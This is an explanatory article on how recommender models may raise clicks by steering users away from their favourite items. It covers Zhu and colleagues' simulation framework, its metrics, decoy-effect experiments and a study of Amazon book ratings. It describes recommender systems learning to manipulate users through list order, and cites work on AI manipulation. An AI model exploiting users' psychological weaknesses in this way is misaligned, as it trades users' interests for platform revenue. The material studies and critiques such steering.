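# Recommender model capacity, training data and the steering of users toward content they do not favour

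## How recommenders work and what counts as unfavoured content

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a particular person from a collection too large to look through, such as videos on a short-video app, products in an online shop or songs on a streaming service. It works mostly from records of what this person and many others have clicked, bought or watched. Platforms run such systems because they are profitable. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) cites an early method at Google News that raised click rates by an average of 38 per cent over unpersonalised recommendations, and a trial at eBay in which the company reported a 500 per cent increase in the value of goods sold.

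Both figures measure what people did, so they don't show whether people got what they wanted. Zhu and colleagues, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and the company Polixir, asked whether gains like these come from models that capture people's preferences better or from models that exploit the way people choose. They knew of no earlier study that had examined this question in current algorithms. Because an experiment on a live platform can cost its owner revenue, they ran four experiments on simulated users. In two, the users followed hand-written rules; in the other two, a neural network had learned their behaviour from real click records. The first version of the paper dates from October 2022. *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* published the revised version, *Understanding or Manipulation*, in February 2024, with more models in the comparison and a new section of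 assumptions about what manipulation is.

### From the catalogue to the click

Suppose someone types "kettle" into a shopping app. A retrieval stage first cuts the catalogue down to a small set of candidates. A ranking model then scores the candidates and sorts them. A reranker takes the top of that list and adjusts each item's position based on the other items there. The result is the slate, the ordered list of items that the user sees at one time. The user clicks on any number of them, or none. The platform logs the slate and the clicks, and its engineers use the log to train the next version of each stage.

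That last step closes a loop. Logged data records how people reacted to whatever an earlier recommender showed them, in the order it showed it, so it is a poor survey of taste. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that designers rarely allow for this, and that common architectures treat a viewer's preferences as fixed even though recommendations change them. They give a toy model of boredom in which a viewer's attention span at the next step is half the present one plus the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at $q$, attention settles at $2q$ and watch time at $2q^2$. Doubling the quality therefore quadruples watch time in the long run, whereas a system that treated attention as fixed would predict only a doubling. Real attention doesn't follow this equation, but the example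 shows how a model can predict a user's current behaviour correctly and still be wrong about how they will behave once its recommendations have changed them.

Some newer systems, called "generative" recommenders, merge the stages into a single network that produces the identifiers of items one after another, much as a language model produces words. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes OneRec, a model built by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which replaces retrieval and ranking at 10.6 per cent of the running cost and generates whole lists at once. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that one model at the streaming service Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking stages that followed them, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41 per cent in the online test.

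The cascade is still the common arrangement. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that generative models mostly serve as its retrieval stage, and that even OneRec works best that way. When OneRec's own top results went straight to users, time spent in the app was about the same as with the existing cascade (+0.01 per cent). When a second model chose among OneRec's 512 candidates, time spent rose by 0.54 per cent over the cascade. The stages are therefore still a fair description of the work, even where one network does several of them. Generating a whole list at once also lets the generator make the choice of one item depend on the others, which used to be the reranker's job.

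Zhu and colleagues divide recommendation into two settings. In slate recommendation, such as a page of search results in a shop, the system uses only what is available in the current round, and the interesting question is how the items on the page affect one another. Sequential recommendation, such as a music queue, runs over many rounds. What the user did in earlier rounds affects later choices, so the effect to look for is one that builds up over time.

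### The models in the experiments

Six models recur in the results. Three of them belong to the slate experiments:

- DeepFM joins a factorisation machine, which captures how pairs of features go together (an age group and a type of product, say), to a deep neural network that handles more complicated combinations. It is a pointwise model: it scores each item without regard to the others on the slate.
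- LambdaFM, as Zhu and colleagues use it, encodes users and items exactly as DeepFM does. The difference lies in training, which penalises it for putting a pair of items in the wrong order, and more heavily where the error does more damage to the ranking. When it recommends, it still encodes each item separately.
- SetRank is a reranker. It uses self-attention, the mechanism at the heart of today's language models, across the whole list, so that an item's score can rise or fall with the company it keeps.

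The sequential experiments use models that take in a user's click history:

- GRU, short for gated recurrent unit, processes past clicks in order and carries a running summary forward from each one to the next.
- DIN, the Deep Interest Network, weights each past click by its relevance to the item under consideration. For a kettle, an old click on a toaster would count for more than one on a novel.
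- BERT4Rec takes over the design of the language model BERT. Training hides random clicks in the history, and the model learns to predict them from the clicks on either side.

These designs date from 2014 to 2020, and reranking in particular has changed since. Older rerankers rescore each item in the context of the initial list, then sort by the new scores. *DeGRe* (2026) notes the weakness that the model scores the items before reordering changes their context. Many later methods generate several complete lists and use an evaluator to pick the one with the highest estimated value. If that value is mainly based on clicks, this search is a more direct way than SetRank to find orders that exploit the user, though Zhu and colleagues did not test such a method.

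### Two causes for one click

A recommender model will win more clicks if it predicts preferences better, or if it has learned from past logs which arrangements lead people to click on things they would otherwise have passed over. The second is possible because of what economists call bounded rationality. People try to choose well, but their memory and time are limited, and their choices depart in regular ways from those of a perfectly consistent chooser.

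*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives the example of a host who refills a bowl of chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or may have preferred to stop but been unable to with the bowl so near, in which case refilling it makes things worse. A platform that treats every click as a sign of what the user wants risks making the same mistake.

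The chips example shows a failure of self-control. Zhu and colleagues are more concerned with errors of comparison and expectation, such as the decoy effect, where a poor alternative makes a similar item look good, and anchoring, where the first thing a person sees affects how they judge the next. Both kinds of error are hard for a platform to detect. Offline tests check how well a model predicts logged clicks, and online tests mostly count new ones, so both treat a click the same way whether the user liked the item or was swayed by how the items were arranged. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a work of philosophy, argues more generally that recommenders depend on behavioural signals, which correlate poorly with second-order desires, meaning what people want to want.

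Telling the two causes apart requires a measure of the user's preferences from before the recommender acted. In the simulations, this is the initial preference score, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown alone, before any recommendations. A fixed number of items with the highest scores are the user's favourites, and everything else is unfavoured. An unfavoured item can still be one the user likes. If the favourites are the top five, the sixth item is unfavoured even if the user likes it almost as much as the fifth. This measure is practical only in simulations, where a researcher can show a simulated user every item in the catalogue, one at a time, and then reset it. A real person would not sit through the whole catalogue, and doing so would change their preferences.

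### What "manipulation" means here

In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues use "manipulation" for systems that exploit psychological weaknesses to do better on online metrics, "either intentionally or unintentionally". Under the more formal definition in the revised version, a recommender has manipulated a user if the user's preferences during the interaction differ from those before it and the difference brings the platform more revenue, for instance through clicks or purchases. The definition leaves out intent because a deliberate design is hard to tell from a side effect of training inside a large neural network, and because Zhu and colleagues take a consequentialist view, on which the harm to the user is the same either way.

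Zhu and colleagues also assume that a click accurately reflects what the user prefers at that moment. This seems odd in a study of flawed choice, because it means that someone lured into a click did prefer the item, the lure having changed their preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* instead treats the person's long-run preference as unchanged and the click as a departure from it. Zhu and colleagues' assumption is practical, since click logs record what users do but not why. However, it makes "change of preference" cover anything from a passing distraction to a new taste in music.

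Other definitions include more conditions. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review the philosophical and technical literature and identify four elements that writers combine in different ways: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent, in their usage, if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its influence serves an objective, which doesn't require a mind. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that people know of and accept is persuasion. One counterfactual test they discuss for harm is whether the person would have been better off, on balance, had the system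 not acted.

Simulated clicks are good evidence about incentive. If one order of the same items draws more clicks than another, and the extra clicks fall on unfavoured items, then a system designed to maximise clicks stands to gain by steering. Most of the trained models here only learn to predict logged clicks, so the incentive may reach them through the data. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text. Zhu and colleagues deliberately set intent aside. The simulations cannot test covertness, because a simulated user is a function that turns items into click probabilities and has no awareness. Harm is harder to judge. The experiments can show the same user the same items in an unbiased order, but they compare only clicks, and nothing establishes that a user is worse off for clicking on a sixth choice.

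Carroll and colleagues criticise Zhu and colleagues for conflating manipulation with influence and counting any significant change in preference as manipulation. This is a little harsh on the October 2022 version, which is the one they cite, because it already ties the word "manipulation" to a gain in online metrics. The main objection still holds, though, and "steering" is the safer word for what the simulations measure. People change without any recommender, and a news service that leaves a reader better informed has also changed that reader, and may well have gained clicks by doing so. Carroll and colleagues also mention software that orders mathematics exercises for students. It would be useless if it did not change what students believe, and a student can ask for exactly that change.

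### Clicking, changing and regretting

Clicking on unfavoured content is different from a change in preferences, and both are different from regret. A listener whose favourites on a music app are all folk songs might click on a dance track because it appears beside a much worse one. She has clicked on an unfavoured item, but her tastes may not have changed. If the app keeps recommending dance tracks for months, she may come to prefer them to folk, which would be a change in her preferences. She might later regret the time she spent on dance music, or she might be delighted to have discovered it.

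The simulations measure the share of clicks that fall on favourites and, in the sequential setting, how far the ranked favourites have moved since the start. They do not measure regret, which cannot be inferred from these two measures. For example, the guest with the chips may have ranked chips first all along. Every handful would then count as a click on a favourite, and the ranking would not have moved, even though the guest wishes the host had taken the bowl away.

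Recommenders may also be a concern if they keep a person's tastes from changing. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, accepts that changing people's preferences could plausibly count as manipulation, but it tests whether the system had made preferences harder to change, which would make readers more predictable and more profitable. The simulations would show no preference shift for a recommender that kept someone's tastes fixed.

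Finding out what users regret requires asking them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would want to spend on it next month and, after they have changed, whether they approve of the change. They consider this approach promising but incomplete. The change has already shaped the user who is asked to approve of it, and philosophers dispute how far the earlier and later selves can be compared. The platform also has a conflict of interest with any user who would like to spend less time on it.

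## Measuring how far a recommender moves users away from their favourites

Simulated users can't report regret, so Zhu and colleagues use only clicks in their framework, Mirror. Mirror can pair any recommender with any program that computes click probabilities from a user and a slate. Each experiment has four stages.

### The four stages of an experiment

The user first goes through the whole catalogue, or the part that matches their query, one item at a time, which gives each item an initial preference score that neighbouring items and earlier recommendations can't affect. Zhu and colleagues built Mirror to detect those two influences, the order of items within a slate and the order in which items arrive over time. It doesn't detect others, such as misleading thumbnails. A misleading thumbnail would attract clicks even if the item appeared alone, so the item would be counted as a favourite.

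Scoring a single item sometimes requires an extra assumption. In one of the hand-written settings, the user chooses a form of transport by comparing its price and travel time with those of the alternatives. If each option were scored alone, there would be nothing to compare it with, and every option would get the same score. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a separate formula for single options, based on the sum of price and time. This formula determines the favourites in that experiment, while the comparison rule determines choices within a list.

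The second stage produces the training data. To avoid simulating the whole chain of earlier recommenders behind a real platform's logs, Zhu and colleagues collect data with oracles, which are policies with direct access to the simulated user. The unbiased oracle ranks items by the user's initial preferences, and the click-seeking oracle searches for arrangements that attract clicks. In each round, a sampler draws candidates from the catalogue, an oracle orders them, and the top few form the slate. The simulation then randomly draws yes-or-no clicks from the user's click probabilities and logs only the clicks, since a real platform never observes the probabilities. Mixing the two oracles' logs in different proportions produces training sets with different amounts of steering.

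In the third stage, a recommender model trains on one of these sets and then makes recommendations to the same simulated users, without access to their initial preference scores. Ordinary offline evaluation would end before the model made these recommendations. Because the model has already learned from these users' logs, the results might differ for new users. The fourth stage computes metrics from the recorded slates and clicks.

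Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, used a different method to separate the recommender's influence from the user's. Some of their simulated users had no tastes. A "lazy" user always took the top item, and another picked from the slate at random, so any trend in what they consumed had to come from the recommender. This suited the paper's case studies, which were about whether systems push popular items. It wouldn't work for Zhu and colleagues' question, because users without tastes have no favourites to be led away from.

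### Click-through rate and the share of clicks on favourites

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a user clicks on item $i$ when it appears in a particular slate of $N$ items, and let $F$ be the user's set of favourites. The click-through rate (CTR) and the favourite click ratio (FCTR) are then

$$CTR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad FCTR = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i}$$

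where the upper sum in FCTR covers only the favourites that are in the slate.

Suppose a shop has five kettles, A to E, and a customer's initial preference scores for them are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The favourites are A and B. When the shop lists the kettles in the order A B C D E, they compete for attention, and the click probabilities are 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 1.25, so CTR is 1.25/5 = 0.25. The two favourites account for 0.90 of that total, so FCTR is 0.90/1.25 = 0.72.

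Favourites are the top items in the whole catalogue, so a slate may contain none of them, and FCTR is then zero however the slate is ordered. A low FCTR can therefore mean that the candidates were poor. Measuring the effect of the ordering requires comparing different orders of the same items.

Zhu and colleagues also write FCTR in a second form, as the average over many visits of the share of clicks that fall on favourites. They equate the two forms, which are not always equal. If a user clicks on one favourite at every visit and on one other item at half of them, the first form, a ratio of sums, gives 1/1.5, or 0.67. The share is 1 on half of the visits and 1/2 on the rest, so the second form gives 0.75. The second form is also undefined for a visit without clicks. Anyone reproducing the figures from sampled clicks would need to know which form to compute.

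### What counts as an unbiased ranking

To judge whether an order steers users, Zhu and colleagues need a neutral order of the same items for comparison. Their unbiased oracle produces one by sorting items by initial preference scores. But their formal definition of an "unbiased ranking" is different and accepts any order in which the click probabilities, given that order, never rise down the list. A steered list can easily meet this condition because people tend to click more on whatever is at the top.

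Zhu and colleagues illustrate the decoy effect in the first version of their paper with an order that puts the user's favourite last. The click probabilities for this order, which exploits the decoy, are 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19 down the list. Because they fall steadily, the definition would class the order as unbiased and its manipulation score would be 1, the value for no manipulation. The definition only makes sense if it means sorting by initial preference, as the oracle does. In this sense, the kettle order A B C D E is an unbiased ranking.

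### The manipulation score

The manipulation score combines two gaps between the order under test, $D$, and the unbiased ranking, $U$:

$$\text{score} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{FCTR_U - FCTR_D}{FCTR_U + FCTR_D},\,0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{CTR_D - CTR_U}{CTR_D + CTR_U},\,0\right\}\right)$$

The favourites gap is how far FCTR has dropped, and the click gap is how far CTR has risen. Dividing by the sum keeps each gap at or below 1, and a change in the opposite direction counts as zero. When items with equal initial scores allow several unbiased rankings, the formula uses the lowest FCTR and the highest CTR among them, which makes both gaps as small as possible.

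The score runs from 1 to $e^2$, or about 7.4, but the upper part of this range is practically unattainable. Halving FCTR while leaving CTR unchanged gives $e^{1/3}$, or about 1.40. Even the oracle that tries every order of a slate to maximize clicks averaged only 1.38 in the experiment on users learned from real search logs, so differences in the second decimal place can matter.

Suppose the shop now lists the kettles in the order C E A B D, so that C benefits from being next to the much worse E. CTR rises to 0.30 and FCTR drops to 0.40. The favourites gap is 0.32/1.12 = 0.286, the click gap is 0.05/0.55 = 0.091, and the score is $\exp(0.377)$, or 1.46. The table adds three other orders, all with invented probabilities.

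| Order of the kettles | Click probabilities of A, B, C, D, E | CTR | FCTR | Manipulation score | CTR × FCTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E (unbiased) | 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| C E A B D | 0.35, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| A B C E D | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| D C A E B | 0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
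| B A C D E | 0.60, 0.48, 0.24, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.22 |

Both versions of the paper state that the score correlates positively with FCTR and negatively with CTR. This is backwards, because under the formula the score rises when FCTR falls or CTR rises. The error is only in the text and doesn't affect the results.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds the two gaps. Zhu and colleagues are interested in "effective manipulations", and their revised definition requires the platform to gain from the change in the user's preferences. Both gaps must therefore be positive, but their sum can be positive when only one is. The order D C A E B loses the shop a fifth of its clicks and still scores 1.20. The order B A C D E wins a fifth more clicks and scores 1.10, even though the clicks are spread over the kettles in the same proportions as before.

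This happened in the published experiment on learned users, where LambdaFM received slightly fewer clicks than SetRank but scored as more manipulative, 1.15 against 1.14, because its FCTR was lower. Multiplying the gaps instead of adding them would keep the score at 1 unless both were positive. The current score has to be read alongside CTR and FCTR.

### Did the favourites lose any clicks?

FCTR is a share, so it can fall for two reasons. Under C E A B D, the customer clicks less on A and B than before. Under A B C E D, the customer clicks on A and B as often as before but more on the other three. In both cases, FCTR drops and the shop gets the same increase in clicks.

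Multiplying CTR by FCTR tells them apart. The total of all click probabilities cancels out, leaving the favourites' click probabilities divided by the number of items, which is favourite clicks per item shown. This product, which is not one of Zhu and colleagues' metrics, falls from 0.18 to 0.12 under C E A B D and stays at 0.18 under A B C E D. It is exact for a single slate but approximate when calculated from published averages over thousands of users, because the product of two averages is usually not the average of the products.

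The recommender has replaced a user's favourites with something worse if they lose clicks, but if they keep their clicks while other items gain some, the user is browsing more, which may not be a loss.

### Preference shift

In the sequential experiments the user changes from round to round, so a researcher can stop the simulation after round $r$, score every item alone again and draw up a new ranked list of favourites. Preference shift compares this list, $L_r$, with the original one, $L_0$. It is one minus rank-biased overlap, a measure of how similar two rankings are:

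$$PS_r = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|L_{0,:d} \cap L_{r,:d}|}{d}$$

The fraction is the proportion of items that the two lists share in their top $d$ places. Each step down the list multiplies the weight by $p$, so a smaller $p$ emphasises the top more.

Suppose a listener's favourites were A, B, C at the start and are now B, A, D, and $p$ is 0.5. The first places differ, the top two places hold the same pair, and the top three share two items, so the agreements are 0, 1 and 2/3. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which gives a weighted sum of 0.333. The formula is an infinite sum, but the lists have only three items. Stopping there would give a preference shift of 0.667, but it would also give two identical lists a shift of 0.125 instead of zero. With $p$ at 0.9, that error would grow to 0.729.

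*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) uses a version of rank-biased overlap for short lists. This version treats the agreement at the last depth as continuing indefinitely. In the example, this adds 2/3 × 0.125, or 0.083, to the overlap, and the preference shift is 0.583. Identical lists have a preference shift of exactly zero.

The choice of $p$ also matters a good deal. If the listener had only replaced the third favourite, giving A, B, D, the shift would be 0.083 with $p$ at 0.5 and 0.27 with $p$ at 0.9. For B, A, D, which also swaps the top two, the shift would be 0.583 and 0.37. Adding the swap therefore makes the shift about seven times as large when $p$ is 0.5, but less than one and a half times as large when $p$ is 0.9.

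Comparing shifts from different experiments is therefore risky. In Zhu and colleagues' two sequential settings, the unbiased oracle alone produced shifts of 0.0024 and 0.65. They attribute the small value to that setting's ten broad topics, most of which keep their relative order, but the length of the lists and the treatment of the sum could also contribute to the difference. Comparisons within one experiment are safer. In one figure, Zhu and colleagues subtract the unbiased oracle's shift from those of the other recommenders, which removes the change that would have happened under a neutral order.

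Preference shift also measures the size of a change but not its direction. A listener who has moved from advertising jingles to Schubert can have the same value as one who has moved from Schubert to jingles. Some measures of recommended lists have a similar weakness. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) examines one that sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and calculates how much the mix recommended to a user differs from the mix in that user's history. The paper illustrates the problem with two users whose recommendations are skewed in opposite directions. The calculation ignores which category is more popular, so a skew towards hits and a skew towards obscure items can get the same value.

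*Identity-Cue Preference Drift* studies how a language model's recommendations change with cues about who the user is. It reports the direction of change separately, by checking whether the list has moved towards items associated with the cue. It also compares the change with those caused by three harmless paraphrases of the request. Both methods would suit simulated users, although the paper applies them to the system's lists, not to users' preferences.

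### A click before and a click after

All of Zhu and colleagues' steering metrics depend on the initial preference score, which is a click probability. A lurid headline can therefore count as a favourite even if the reader doesn't value it, and a recommender that moved the reader on to something better would get a lower FCTR. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) criticises the usual metrics for treating behaviour as the truth about satisfaction, although clicks don't reveal, for instance, how confident people are in their decisions. Mirror's metrics make the same assumption about behaviour before the recommender acted.

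The comparison still has some value. The same user, with the same weaknesses, produces the clicks in both cases, so a difference in clicks between two orders of the same items must come from the order. The comparison can't show that the earlier clicks were the better ones.

Live platforms have no clean baseline, because their users have already had years of recommendations, but they can still estimate other counterfactuals. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes metrics for Netflix that estimate how much value the service would lose if it removed a title and the recommender showed its next-best alternative instead. The metrics also correct for how likely the recommender was to show each title, so that a film doesn't score well just because it was widely shown. They are meant to separate the quality of the content from the behaviour of the algorithm, which is close to Zhu and colleagues'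 concern. But they define value as a reward such as clicks or continued use of the service, so a title that lured people in would still count as valuable if no alternative lured them equally well.

### Barrier-to-Exit and the Amazon study

Barrier-to-Exit measures the opposite danger, that a system keeps using an outdated picture of a user. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced it in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* as a proxy for the effort a user must make before a recommender adjusts to a change in their preferences. For each period and category, such as cookbooks, the user's revealed preference $c$ is the sum of their ratings, each multiplied by the item's relevance to the category. Two thresholds lie two standard deviations above and below the recent average of $c$. When $c$ goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, the barrier is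 the sum of the values of $c$ in between.

For example, a reader's cookbook score might spike, run at 9, 7 and 6 for the next three quarters and then collapse. The barrier would be the sum of those three scores, 22, which is meant to reflect all the middling ratings the reader had to supply before the change was complete. But a reader who gradually lost interest in cookbooks would produce the same 22 in a shop with no recommender. Rakova and Chowdhury tried the metric on MovieLens, an academic film-recommendation site. Its recommendation lists were not public, so the calculation leaves out what the system recommended. They acknowledge that a full analysis would require simulating counterfactual worlds.

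*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, by Jonathan Rystrøm, applies the metric to a commercial system, using about 51 million Amazon book ratings by some 15 million users from 1998 to 2018. Rystrøm kept the roughly 350,000 users with more than 20 ratings. About 51,000 of them had changed their preferences in the sense the metric requires (50,626 in the text, 51,208 in the results table). Their ratings yielded 84,806 barriers in 330 categories. The data had no scores for how well a book fitted a category, so Rystrøm estimated them from how often categories occurred together.

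Rystrøm then fitted a regression to the logarithm of the barrier, with the year and the user's number of ratings in the period as predictors and a separate baseline for each user and each category. He had to include the number of ratings because the barrier is a sum, which grows when people rate more. The barrier rose by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the two decades. The standard error was about a twentieth of the yearly effect, and the estimate stayed the same when he removed eight problematic categories. A different type of model also showed a rise, but it fitted too poorly to be strong evidence.

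The trend is statistically solid, but its cause is unclear. Amazon's catalogue, its customers and their reviewing habits all changed over those twenty years, and the model combines all these changes in a single time trend. Ratings are also a small part of the data Amazon's recommender uses, and Rystrøm thinks the main feedback loop probably runs through browsing and buying. The sample consists of unusually active reviewers, with few observations from the early years. It excludes anyone whose tastes changed overnight, because there are no ratings in between to add up. Rakova and Chowdhury had warned that the metric was meant for individuals and did not generalise easily across users. Using a separate baseline for each user only partly addresses this problem.

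Rystrøm concedes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. He suggests, as one alternative, creating fake customer profiles and having them interact with a recommender in controlled ways. Like Mirror, this would let the researcher decide what the user does and record what the system recommends, but the recommender would be real.

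## How the order of a list can win clicks for worse items

A shop can win clicks without improving its goods by changing what customers compare them with. One way is to use the decoy effect. Suppose someone is choosing between two options, a target and a competitor, each better than the other in some respect. A third option, the decoy, is then added that is worse than the target on every count but better than the competitor on one. People then tend to favour the target because it looks good beside the plainly inferior decoy. Zhu and colleagues based their first experiment on this effect, using a simulated traveller who chooses between types of transport by time and price.

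### Two coaches and a train

The names here replace the study's labels, d1 to d4. The train is fast and expensive, and the coach is slow and cheap. The bad coach is slower and more expensive than the coach. The stopping train is between the train and the coach in both time and price. Time and price are on arbitrary scales where lower is better. The last column comes from the study's separate formula for an option that appears alone.

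| Option | Time | Price | Initial preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train (d3) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| Stopping train (d4) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.512 |
| Coach (d1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 |
| Bad coach (d2) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.401 |

The traveller has a single favourite, the train. When several options are in view, the traveller chooses so as to avoid regret. Write $h_i$ for the time and $m_i$ for the price of option $i$. Its regret is then

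$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[\max(h_i - h_j,\,0) + \max(m_i - m_j,\,0)\right]$$

so an option collects regret whenever another one is faster or cheaper, and gets no credit for being faster or cheaper itself. The probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-R_i}}{e^{L} + \sum_j e^{-R_j}}$$

where the sum covers all the options in view. The term $e^{L}$ stands for choosing nothing, and Zhu and colleagues set $L$ to −1.

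When only the coach and the train are in view, the coach has a regret of 0.7 because the train is 0.7 faster, and the train has a regret of 0.6 because the coach is 0.6 cheaper, so the train is slightly ahead. Adding the bad coach leaves the coach's regret at 0.7, because the bad coach is no better than the coach in any respect. But the bad coach is 0.4 cheaper than the train, which raises the train's regret to 1.0.

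| In view | Coach | Train | Bad coach | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach and train | 0.35 | 0.39 | – | 0.26 |
| Coach, train and bad coach | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Nearly all of the bad coach's share comes from the train, so the other coach is now about a third more likely to be chosen than the train. If the bad coach had drawn from both options in proportion to their shares, the train would still lead.

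This effect is weaker than the well-known decoy effect. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021) defines the attraction effect, another name for the decoy effect, as an increase in the target's own chance of being chosen. Here the coach's chance falls from 0.35 to 0.33. The regret formula can produce the stronger effect, but only when the decoy takes more weight from the competitor than it adds of its own.

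A traveller who ends up on the coach also loses very little by the study's own measure, since the train is the favourite by 0.525 to 0.500.

### Moving the favourite to the bottom

A recommender that orders a list affects who sees the decoy and what they see it next to, though the decoy, here the bad coach, is on the slate in any order. The simulated traveller always looks at the first position, at the second with probability 0.8 and at the third with probability 0.6. If these glances are independent, the traveller sees only the top two options in about a third of visits (0.8 × 0.4). A traveller who has seen only the two coaches faces an easy comparison, in which choosing the better coach involves no regret, and picks one of them with probability 0.82. A traveller who has seen only the train and the better coach faces a real trade-off and picks one with probability 0.74. Putting the two coaches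 on top therefore brings in clicks from people who would otherwise have left without clicking.

The first version of Zhu and colleagues' paper gives figures for four list orders. The revised version adds a formula for combining the glances, but the formula omits the probability of not looking at a position, so it doesn't help check the figures. The last column is CTR times FCTR, or favourite clicks per item shown.

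| Slate | Position of the train | CTR | FCTR | CTR × FCTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, coach, bad coach | First | 0.2559 | 0.4992 | 0.128 |
| Train, coach, bad coach | Last | 0.2642 | 0.2415 | 0.064 |
| Train, coach, stopping train | First | 0.2663 | 0.4508 | 0.120 |
| Train, coach, stopping train | Last | 0.2663 | 0.2140 | 0.057 |

When the slate includes the bad coach, putting the two coaches on top raises clicks by 3.2 per cent and halves the clicks on the favourite. Zhu and colleagues present this as the decoy effect. The rise in clicks, which is the incentive to put the favourite last, does depend on the decoy, because the same reordering doesn't raise clicks when the stopping train replaces the bad coach. But the favourite loses about half its clicks in both cases, almost entirely because it is last in a list that people don't always finish.

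### Why a reranker can learn this and a pointwise model cannot

A pointwise model scores each item without regard to the rest of the list, then sorts by score, so it must put the coach above the train in every list or in none. But the rule that wins more clicks puts the coach first only when the bad coach is also in the list and can be placed below it. SetRank can learn such a rule because its scores depend on the whole list, so the coach's score can rise when the bad coach is present.

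A pointwise model can still steer users, but more crudely. If the two kinds of slate are equally common and the logs come from an oracle that always puts the two coaches on top, the click probabilities that Zhu and colleagues give for each position imply that users would click the coach about 32 per cent of the time and the train about 23 per cent. A pointwise model trained on these averages would put the coach above the train on every slate, including those with no decoy, where the platform gains nothing from it.

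Zhu and colleagues generated 100 groups of four options, with random variation in time and price and the two attributes swapped in half the groups. When a slate had a decoy, the click-seeking oracle put the target and its decoy on top, while the unbiased oracle put the favourite first. When a slate had no decoy, both oracles put the favourite first or last at random, so even the "unbiased" data ranked the favourite last on half of those slates.

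When all the training data came from the click-seeking oracle, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM and had a lower FCTR. The paper gives these results only as a chart. In the paper's first version, the chart's click-rate axis runs from 0.259 to 0.267, so SetRank's advantage in clicks is at most about 3 per cent. Every simulated traveller had the same tastes. That suits a test of whether a model can exploit a known weakness, but it also means a better model had no individual preferences to learn, so it could hardly gain extra clicks by understanding users rather than steering them.

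### Clicks learned from search logs

The second experiment replaces the hand-written traveller with AICM, a neural network trained to imitate the clicks in the TianGong-ST search logs. One part of AICM generates clicks while a second part learns to tell them from human ones, which pushes the first to generate more realistic clicks. The generator works from the top of the page to the bottom, so its click probability for each result depends on the results above it and on whether the user clicked on the previous one, but not on anything further down. A decoy could therefore affect a result only from a higher position.

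Zhu and colleagues simulated 35,000 users, each represented by one query with ten candidate results. At each visit, the simulation drew five of the ten at random, and the model under test ordered them. The click-seeking oracle tried all 120 possible orders. Each user contributed ten pages of training data, five from each oracle, for a mix ratio of 0.5. The last two columns of the table convert the averages into clicks per hundred pages, and are approximate because they multiply averages.

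| Ranking by | CTR | FCTR | Manipulation score | Clicks on favourites | Clicks on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased oracle | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1.0000 | 82.2 | 15.9 |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 | 75.0 | 25.5 |
| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 | 72.3 | 28.3 |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 | 74.1 | 27.5 |
| Click-seeking oracle | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 | 63.9 | 52.3 |

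Comparing the two oracles shows how much steering is possible. On the same kinds of pages, with the same simulated users, the click-seeking oracle gets 18 per cent more clicks than the unbiased one. Favourites lose about 18 clicks per hundred pages and other items gain about 36, so the increase isn't just extra browsing.

The trained models differ much less. SetRank gets about 1 per cent more clicks than DeepFM. Per hundred pages, that is one extra click, with about two more on other items and one fewer on favourites. The direction fits the claim that a model of the whole list steers users more, but the effect is tiny and the published table has no error bars. SetRank also predicted the logged clicks best. The chance that it scored a clicked result above an unclicked one was 0.705, against 0.660 for DeepFM, so an engineer who relied on the usual offline tests would have picked it.

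The gap between any of the models and the unbiased oracle is much larger than the gaps between the models. With DeepFM, which cannot represent interactions within a page, users' favourite items get about seven fewer clicks per hundred pages than with the oracle. With SetRank, they get about eight fewer.

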